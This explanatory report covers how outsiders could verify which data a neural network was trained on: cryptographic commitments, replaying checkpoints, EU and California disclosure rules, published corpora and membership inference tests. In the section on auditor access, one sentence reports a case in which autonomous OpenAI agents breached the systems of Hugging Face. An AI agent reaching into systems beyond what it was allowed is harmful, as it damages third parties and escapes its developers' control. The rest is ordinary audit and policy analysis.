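# Verifying after the fact which data a neural network was trained on

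## What has to be proved, and what the verifier gets to see

Training-data verification is the problem of checking, from outside, which data went into a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples such as text, images and code. The examples shape what the finished model can do, so regulators, customers, copyright holders and rival governments have reasons to ask about them. Mostly, they have to rely on what the developer tells them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named the problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and defined it formally.

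Suppose a company releases a language model and states that it kept a list of two hundred flagged websites, including some forums where people trade software exploits, out of the training data. The company is the trainer, the party that trained the model and makes a claim about its data (papers often say "prover"). An outsider who wants to know whether the claim is true is the verifier.

### From data to weights

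A training run is a long series of small steps. In each one, the trainer's computers take a batch of examples and measure how badly the current weights predict them, a quantity known as the loss. They then calculate the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved, and shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write step i as a function:

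f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, d for the batch, and s for the optimizer state, which consists of running values (typically averages of past gradients) that the training method carries from step to step. Anyone who has these three inputs and the code can repeat the step. In this scheme, data can influence the weights only through the batches or through the run's initial weights and optimizer state.

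A model's final weights depend on the order of its training data as well as the content. Suppose a toy model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it is trained on. Training on 2 and then 4 moves the weight to 1 and then to 2.5. Training on 4 and then 2 moves it to 2, where it stays.

Trainers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, for 18,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 8.8 billion. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so neighbouring checkpoints are almost half a billion tokens apart. The data, their order, the settings and the checkpoints make up the training transcript, the fullest record that a trainer can hand over.

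### Why two honest runs differ

Repeating a training step on another machine usually gives almost, but not exactly, the same weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

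Most training is done on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads in a way that depends on the chip and the software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists several design choices that change the order of addition. It also notes that the matrix units in successive generations of Nvidia chips differ in their internal arithmetic.

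The individual discrepancies are tiny, but training compounds them. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled a million random numbers before adding them up, and the total changed by less than a trillionth. They also trained a small network, which sorts 2,708 scientific papers by topic, 1,000 times on identical inputs on one machine. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar loss. Switching to a deterministic version of the one operation responsible removed the variation but increased the run time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

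That remedy works within one type of chip. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that training diverged between three types of Nvidia GPU even when the software version, random seed and deterministic settings were fixed. Small differences can also grow. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), showed that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a very different final model.

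Reproduction error is the difference between the results of two honest runs of the same training step. Unless the trainer and verifier take special measures to match their rounding, a verifier who repeats part of a run has to accept any result within some tolerance. A dishonest trainer can try to keep falsified results within that tolerance.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that share one. So a trainer who publishes the hash of a dataset has fixed the dataset without revealing it. If the trainer later produces an altered copy, the hash will not match. Such a published fingerprint is a commitment. (Where outsiders could guess the contents,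 the trainer mixes in a secret random number before hashing, so that nobody can confirm a guess.)

One hash over a whole dataset has a drawback: to check a single page against it, the verifier needs the entire dataset. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, removes the drawback. Take four web pages, p₁ to p₄:

1. The trainer hashes each page, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. The trainer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes again: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
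3. The trainer hashes that pair to get the root, r = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and publishes r.

To prove that p₃ is in the committed set, the trainer reveals p₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes p₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with r. The verifier never sees the other three pages. The proof grows slowly with the dataset, reaching about thirty hashes for a billion pages. The trainer can also prove that a page is absent from the committed set if the tree is suitably ordered.

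The same device works for checkpoints. Under the protocol in *OVIG* (2026), the trainer posts a Merkle root over its saved states before the verifier picks which intervals to check, so the trainer cannot repair a bad checkpoint after learning which intervals were picked.

A commitment fixes what the trainer declared but doesn't prove that the declaration is true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a hash-chained training ledger in which each entry records the documents in a batch and a commitment to the resulting weights. An auditor can confirm that the ledger is intact and ends in the claimed model, but according to the paper, these checks do not verify that the training ran as recorded. In the example, the company could train on the flagged forums, leave them out of the committed dataset, and still publish a valid Merkle root.

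### Three claims about the data

Let D be the dataset that the trainer declares, X the material on the flagged list, and T everything that the trainer really used. The trainer might make any of these claims:

- **Inclusion:** the trainer used D. Every item in D is also in T.
- **Completeness:** the trainer used nothing but D. Every item in T is also in D.
- **Exclusion:** the trainer did not use X. No item is in both X and T.

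If completeness holds and a search of D finds no flagged pages, exclusion follows, because any flagged page in T would also be in D, where the search would find it. Inclusion does not establish exclusion in this way. Suppose D holds ten million harmless pages, and the company trained on all of them plus 50,000 pages from the exploit forums. Each of the ten million pages would pass any test of whether the company used it, but the exclusion claim would still be false.

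Most of the difficulty comes from this asymmetry. A trainer can demonstrate inclusion by pointing to things that exist, such as a page, a batch, or the effect of that batch on the weights, but completeness is a claim about everything else that might have happened during the run. Choi and colleagues name the corresponding frauds in the conference version of their paper. In a data subtraction attack, the trainer reports D but secretly trains on only part of it, which breaks inclusion. This would matter to a regulator who had required certain safety training. In a data addition attack, which the company in the example would commit, the trainer reports D but secretly trains on more, which breaks completeness. Liu and Sharma likewise provide separate queries for whether a sample was in the run and whether it was absent, and they aim to certify that a run had "no undeclared updates".

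T has to include the data behind the starting weights. A company could train on the forums for a month, save the weights, and report a second run that starts from them and uses only clean pages. Every batch in that report would be genuine, but the forum data would be missing. Choi and colleagues therefore say that a verifier may want to establish that a model did not start from the weights of an undisclosed earlier model.

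Exclusion claims also vary in strength. One aim on the same list is to detect whether a trainer who declared n items from a permitted distribution added kn items from a disallowed one, where k is a fraction the verifier cares about. Another is to detect whether the trainer used one particular item. A check that reliably detects undeclared data equal to 5% of the declared data might satisfy a regulator worried about a model's general skill at writing exploits, but it would be of little use to a publisher looking for a single book.

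The verifier can avoid having to establish completeness by looking in the finished model for traces of X itself. If a test finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the test would have found traces had the model been trained on X.

### What the verifier holds

Which of these claims a verifier can hope to check depends on what the trainer lets it see.

| The verifier holds | What it can do in principle | What stays out of reach |
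|---|---|---|
| An API, a channel for sending inputs and receiving outputs | Look for signs in the outputs that the model has met particular text | The data, the weights, any record of the run |
| The weights | Also measure the loss on any text exactly, and study the model's internal activity | The data and the record of the run |
| The full transcript | Search the declared data for flagged sources; repeat stretches of training and compare | Data that the trainer used and left out, if the forgery is good enough |
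| Presence during training, in person or through trusted chips or network monitors | Compare the transcript with records made at the time | Anything done on hardware that nobody watched |

Auditors have black-box access to a model when they see only its inputs and outputs, and white-box access when they see inside it, but sources differ on whether white-box access includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes both the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits the term to weights, activations and architecture, and classes training data, logs and source code as "outside-the-box" access. Under this narrower definition, a verifier with white-box access might not see any of the training data.

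In practice, outsiders tend to start with the limited access at the top of the table. *AI Forensics* uses an external regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of a black-box investigator, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals and training data as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Companies cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons for restricting access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe one case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, in which autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

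Goyal and colleagues also ask whether auditors can make up for poor access with more queries and more computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who swaps in false responses. None of the three audits concerned training data, and it would be a mistake to apply the more hopeful result there. More queries can improve a statistical guess about whether a model was trained on a given page, but they cannot produce a list of the files it was trained on.

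A transcript is far more informative, but also far more sensitive. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a compromise that uses a cluster of chips trusted by both sides and cut off from the outside world. The trainer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the data and checkpoints onto the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes and runs the agreed checks, so the verifier learns the outcome without seeing the raw data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a similar view of a mutually trusted data center, and argues that re-running parts of a full transcript there could verify practically every property of a training run, including its data.

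A verifier that can monitor training as it happens also gets records that the trainer did not write afterwards. In Shavit's design, the chips log a hash of the planned data and settings at the start, and software built into the chips occasionally saves a piece of the weights during training. When the hash is logged, the trainer does not know what weights the chips will record, so it cannot prepare a false plan that would lead to them.

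### A definition of proof

Choi and colleagues state what a successful protocol would have to achieve. The trainer has trained on an ordered dataset D∗ with settings M∗, and the result is the final weights W∗ and a witness J∗, meaning evidence of how the computation went. In practice the witness is the series of checkpoints. The verifier applies a procedure V that returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. Honest evidence should nearly always pass:

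Pr[V(D∗, M∗, J∗, W∗, c₂) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁

The term c₂ stands for the verifier's own random choices, such as which stretches to inspect. The probability also runs over the hardware noise in the original training, which is why the definition cannot promise acceptance every time. Against this stands a dishonest trainer, who knows the true record and builds from it a spoof (D, M, J) with D ≠ D∗. For every method of building spoofs that is computationally feasible, the verifier should nearly always reject:

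Pr[V(D, M, J, W∗, c₂) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. The weights W∗ are the same in both lines because the model has already been released, and only the account of how it was trained can change. Since D ≠ D∗ covers additions as well as deletions, a protocol that met this definition would establish completeness. The verifier would then only need to search D for the flagged sites.

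In the preprint of their paper, Choi and colleagues break the task into two conditions. *Uniqueness* requires that the trainer cannot find, even with a great deal of time, a second dataset on which honest training would have produced the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints. *Faithfulness* requires that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the data.

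The toy model with one weight shows how uniqueness and faithfulness can each fail. It reached 2.5 by training on 2 and then 4, but it would also have reached 2.5 by training on 0 and then 5. Uniqueness fails because a trainer could report 0 and 5, with the matching checkpoints, and pass a complete re-run. Faithfulness fails if the trainer reports 2 and 4 but gives the middle checkpoint as 3. Repeating the second step exposes the false checkpoint, because training on 4 from 3 leads to 3.5, not 2.5. Large networks leave much less freedom than a single weight, but one simple trick works at any size if the rules allow it. The trainer declares that the released weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. Choi and colleagues try to secure uniqueness by tying the starting weights and the data order to a hash of the dataset. To secure faithfulness, they look for fresh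 memorization at each checkpoint and re-run some stretches of training. They offer these tools as heuristics and do not prove that the tools meet the definition.

The definition is also demanding because it treats a spoof that hides one page the same as one that hides a million. Shavit's earlier version, which also covers the settings of the run, counts a transcript as a spoof only if it differs from the truth by more than some threshold, for instance in the number of items inserted or deleted. It also rates a protocol by how much time the verifier needs and how much a forger would need. Shavit's version is less ambitious and closer to what anyone has built, but a false claim to have excluded a small source could fall below the threshold.

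### Why the verifier cannot re-run everything

Shavit gives four reasons why it is unworkable for a verifier with a full transcript to repeat the whole training run and check that it produces the same model. Trainers will not want to reveal their data, weights and settings; repeating the run would take as much computation as the original; hardware noise would make the two runs drift apart; and a spoof that breaks uniqueness would pass anyway. Using a trusted cluster addresses the secrecy concern, and restarting from each checkpoint keeps the drift small, but the verifier would still have to repeat all the computation.

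Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. They also estimate that MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, each spent around $30 million over a year. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimates, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that checked every model by repeating its training in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

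A practical verifier therefore repeats a sample of the run and relies on tests that take less computation for the rest. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient protocol will almost certainly miss a spoof that differs from the truth in only a few items. In their GPT-2 run, ten million tokens of flagged text, roughly a hundred books, would fill 21 of the 18,000 batches. A trainer could slip all 21 in between two neighbouring checkpoints, and a verifier who re-ran two of the 18 stretches between checkpoints at random would have a one in nine chance of choosing the right one.

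## Developers' disclosures and published training sets

Few outsiders get a transcript to replay. For most commercial models, they have only the developer's description of the training data, which the European Union and California now require developers to publish. A few research groups release the data itself.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while those already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Developers fill in a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a "common minimal baseline".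 One of its aims, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, is to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

The form covers public datasets, private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data, but it does not require a full inventory. For scraped websites, large developers have to name only the tenth of domains from which they took the most content, so a developer could answer honestly without naming a small exploit forum. Developers report the size of their training data in three broad bands. Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal blog, points out that the top band, for more than ten trillion tokens of text, has no upper limit. The training sets of Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion weights all fall into it. Ten million tokens of flagged text would make up less than a millionth of any dataset in that band.

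In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Anthropic answers "Not applicable" in the same field of its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Readers cannot confirm either answer, so they cannot rule out that flagged data came in through the starting weights. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a report that accompanies the model, OpenAI (2026) describes the training data in very general terms, listing "information that is publicly available on the internet", information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

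Compliance has improved. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found early in the year that no major provider had published a summary. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now contains 80 summaries, plus 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab could find none. No official register exists, so the lab has to search company websites for the summaries.

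The lab has graded 64 of these disclosures for transparency and for usefulness to the people they are supposed to help. GPT-6 Astra's received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers with open models. The lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, which scores each section separately, gives OpenAI's account of the public datasets used to train GPT-6 Astra 7 out of 100 for usefulness.

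The section on scraped websites has the worst gap for an exclusion claim. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reviewed the summaries it had found by August. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped.

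Most providers also mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. With the version, an outsider could check whether the archive held a page from a flagged site, but not whether the developer had filtered the page out before training. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues more broadly that disclosure rules leave the practices and standards behind a dataset hidden. The company in the running example could publish an accurate summary in the usual style whether or not it had trained on the exploit forums.

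### Whether an authority can check

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Euractiv reported that week in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules. Companies must answer formal requests. The Commission can also evaluate models, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

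On paper, the EU does not have to rely on the developer's word. The Act also obliges developers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and the AI Office can demand to see it. But recital 108, in the Act's preamble, says the office should monitor whether developers have published a summary and adopted a copyright policy, without checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The steps reported so far are written questions, which the developer answers. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to answer truthfully, but it does not help the office discover undeclared data independently. Mätzler notes that the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who had seen the exploit forums in a training folder could use it to report them, even if the developer had not declared them.

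California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less. Developers must post a high-level summary covering 12 categories of information for any generative AI system made available since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The categories include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. In the first filings, OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions, without details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law creates no power to inspect the data and sets no penalty of its own.

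xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 to overturn California's training data transparency law, AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal court refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed. The company argues that data it obtained from others has become its own trade secret, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. If the courts accept that argument, there will be little room for more specific public disclosure.

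*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares rules like these to nutrition labels on food. An inspector can check a food label by having the food tested in a laboratory, but no test can yet list the data a model was trained on.

### Models published with their data

Some developers release nearly everything in a training transcript. The classic example is Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion weights that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained the models on the Pile, a public text collection, and published the code needed to reconstruct every batch in order. Each run took 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each, and EleutherAI saved a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps. Because all of this is public, researchers who study verification often experiment on Pythia checkpoints.

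The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has done the same at larger scale with its OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) describes the public corpus of three trillion tokens on which the institute trained OLMo-1B, an early model. In November 2025 the institute released Olmo 3, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

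Swiss universities released Apertus in 2025 in sizes up to 70 billion weights. Its developers say they removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages archived before the site opted out. They published checkpoints and the scripts for preparing the data, so anyone can recreate the data and search it for pages from a site that had opted out. Finding such a page would refute the developers' claim about the declared data, while finding none would support the claim only for that data.

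Such a search is far more informative than a summary because the verifier can choose what to look for, such as an address, a forum username, or a sentence from a particular post. The verifier still has to allow for copies, because a search by domain would miss a page from a flagged forum that was copied to another site with its address and formatting changed.

Published corpora can also disappear. The Pile included Books3, a large collection of pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after a copyright complaint. Once a corpus has been taken down, a verifier may need someone else's copy, and it would be hard to prove that the copy matches the original without a commitment made at the time of training.

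### Searching trillions of words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds long passages in an OLMo model's output that also occur word for word in its training corpus, and displays the documents that contain them.

Reading through trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All the places where "open the config file" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list. To find them, the program compares the phrase with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats. About 42 steps are enough for a list of three trillion entries.

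This speed requires exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variables and functions had been renamed. Each changed name splits a matching passage into shorter fragments that are common to many files, so the true source no longer ranks first. The test scored each method by how high it ranked the true source, with 100% meaning always first. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored between 29.7 and 45.3 points below a competing method called HST. OLMoTrace scored higher than HST on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name.

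A match between a model's output and a published corpus also does not establish that the model learned the passage from the matching document. Stock phrases occur in thousands of documents, and estimating how much any one of them influenced an answer requires different methods. A missing match can be more informative to a verifier. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive forum post that is not in the published corpus, and the post was neither in the prompt nor retrieved online, the developer would need to explain how the model learned it. But a model can learn from a source without ever reproducing it, so finding no such cases does little to show that the published corpus is complete.

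### Why a published corpus is still a claim

A published corpus is only the dataset the developer says it used. However many people search the corpus, its contents can't show that a particular set of weights came from those files and no others.

Ordinary performance tests also cannot link a model to its published training set. *Dolma* compares OLMo-1B with TinyLlama, a model of similar size that other researchers had trained on a different corpus with roughly as many tokens. The two models scored within five percentage points of each other on tests of school science, reading and common sense. Since different corpora can produce such similar scores, a verifier could hardly detect a small undeclared source from the scores.

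Checkpoints better connect the declared data to the model, because an outsider with suitable hardware could replay the training between two of them. For Pythia, replaying 1,000 steps takes about 0.7% of the compute used for the full run. The replay would test whether the declared batches account for the change in the weights between the two checkpoints, which searching the data cannot do. How far a dishonest trainer could fake the checkpoints is a separate problem.

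Open releases therefore give outsiders the materials to check what a model was trained on, which is much more than a disclosure form provides. Publishing these materials is also a risk for the trainer, because anyone can run the check at any time. However, the models that regulators worry about most are not released this way. The leading American companies publish neither the corpus nor the checkpoints of their strongest models.

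### Lawyers and auditors

Authors and newspapers have inspected some closed datasets through copyright suits, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let authors' representatives examine training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. For *The New York Times* and other newspapers, it set up two virtual machines where their lawyers and experts could search the data. In a letter to the court that November, the lawyers wrote that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased their results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, but it shows how much inspectors depend on the company they are inspecting.

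Litigants can also obtain emails, download records and sworn testimony, which may expose data that the developer left out of its public account. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He also found that it had trained on only some of its collection and had kept copies it had decided not to train on. So a file on the company's servers does not prove that the company trained on it; the verifier also needs a record of what went into the training run. Proving that data was excluded is harder still, because the lawyers can search only the storage that the company identifies. Whatever they find may stay under a confidentiality order.

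Outside auditors might eventually get regular access without a lawsuit. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines for the five commitments, which cover a safety team, the auditor, a roadmap for technical controls, minimum standards for those controls, and a board review.

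None of the five pledges mentions training data or specifies what an auditor may see. The companies could grant access to training data in their contracts with the auditors, but the pledges do not require it. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

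## Testing a finished model for traces of particular data

When a developer publishes neither its data nor its checkpoints, an outsider can still test the model itself. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so a model that trained on a forum post should predict that post slightly better than it otherwise would. A membership test uses this difference to judge whether a given text was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried the idea on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and the fact that a person's record is in such a dataset can itself be sensitive.

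### How a membership test works

A language model's loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low loss alone proves little, because any decent model can predict a stock phrase. A tester therefore needs a baseline for how hard the text is. The usual choice is a reference model that never saw the text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, a 2026 paper of that title, describes the resulting score as the loss under the suspect model minus the loss under the reference model:

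L(x; θ) − L(x; θ_ref)

With made-up numbers, a test of one forum post could go like this:

1. The tester finds a loss of 2.60 under the suspect model and 2.70 under the reference model, so the score is −0.10.
2. The tester calculates the same score for 1,000 similar posts that the suspect model did not train on.
3. Ten of those 1,000 scores fall below −0.08, so the tester sets the threshold there.
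4. The post's score is below the threshold, and the tester reports it as training data.

This test wrongly flags ten of the 1,000 unused posts, which is a false-positive rate of 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of posts used in training that the test flags at the same threshold. Anyone who wants to accuse a company based on one post needs a test with a high true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

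Researchers often report a less demanding measure, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unused text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Testers without a reference model use baselines that take less compute. They might compare the tested model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression, or with the loss on a slightly altered copy. A method called Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens, where having trained on the text should help the model most.

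### Why the early results misled

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob and tested it on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages. The supposed training texts dated from before 2017 and the unused ones from after the start of 2023. Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of about 0.7 on the Pythia models, which looked promising.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that the method was mostly detecting the passages' dates. EleutherAI had held out a validation set from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. When Maini and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from the training and validation sets, the AUC fell to about 0.5. They then replaced WikiMIA's older passages with validation passages and kept the passages from after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither group, yet the AUC was again 0.7. Newer articles mention newer events,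 which an older model predicts less well whether or not it trained on the older articles.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* Across models of 160 million to 12 billion weights trained on the Pile, the tests did barely better than guessing in most settings. They attribute this to the combination of a huge dataset and few passes over it, and to the overlap between used and unused text, which can share long passages.

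A verifier could easily make the same mistake with the exploit forums. Posts written after the model's release would mention different software versions and use different slang from older posts, so a verifier who compared the two sets could wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the forums.

### What stronger tests achieve

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, removed these giveaways from a comparison on OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models. They matched used and unused texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. To check the matching, they trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. They ran 18 membership tests on models of 1 to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by both the simple compression baseline and a more elaborate method.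 On text from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from web pages, papers and code, the compression baseline reached only 0.61 even on the largest model. Undoing the matching changed AUCs by as much as 0.42.

These tests may fail because training leaves too little evidence or because they are too crude to find it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this using far more computing power. They used LiRA, a test that compares the suspect model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 for each test. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's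 size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. For many individual texts, changing the random seed used in training could reverse the test's verdict.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the ideal experiment, in which two models differ only in whether they saw the text. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's main training from the official checkpoint, using the official data in the official order. They inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens. The reference model was the Allen Institute's own run, which had seen everything else but not the insertions.

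For documents the model saw once during this stage and never before, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.022 more than for their held-out partners, making each token about 2% more probable. Variation between documents hides an effect this small in most individual cases. The main test had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rescaling the scores token by token and setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised the detection rate to 31.4%. Even these results depend on a reference model that no outside verifier would have. Tests without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance when the researchers pooled the sources.

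A test that detects 3.8% of training pages and wrongly flags 1% of other pages will produce mostly false positives if few of the tested pages are training data. If a company trained on 1,000 of 100,000 suspect pages, the test would correctly flag 38 pages and wrongly flag 990. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that LiRA's flags become much less reliable when training texts are rare among the candidates and the model is not overfitted.

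### Pooling evidence from a whole collection

A verifier testing for a whole collection, such as a website or an author's books, can combine weak evidence from many texts. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, when the test used the exact reference. With a reference model trained on the same official data in a different order, the test required 14 pairs. With only the published checkpoint from before the final stage, it required 87.

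Maini and colleagues developed a version called dataset inference, which doesn't require a specially trained reference model. An author who suspects that a company trained on a book supplies passages from the book and comparable passages that the company cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's losses then does the following:

1. It splits both sets in half and runs 52 membership tests on the first halves.
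2. It fits a linear model that gives more weight to the tests that best separate the published passages from the private ones.
3. It applies these weights to the second halves and checks with a t-test whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the company had not used the book. On the largest Pythia model, dataset inference gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 passages from each set. When the researchers compared two sets that Pythia had never trained on, no p-value fell below 0.1. That cut-off is lax, since one innocent developer in ten would get a p-value below it by chance, but many of the p-values for training data were below 10⁻³⁰.

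The private passages have to resemble the published ones in every way that affects the loss. In the Pile, a random split guarantees this. For the exploit forums, the verifier would need similar posts that never went online, and few forums have a stock of these. A variant in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses the model's outputs and doesn't need its losses, but it can fail if the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples.

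### Whether anyone can know the false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that neither kind of test can support an accusation against the developer of a large closed model. Their objection concerns what a false-positive rate means. Imagine that the developer collected a dataset containing the text x, flipped a coin, and removed x if it came up heads, leaving D₀. The claim that an accuser has to reject is that the developer trained on D₀. If T is the test's score and S the range of scores that leads to an accusation, the false-positive rate is

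FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f trained on D₀

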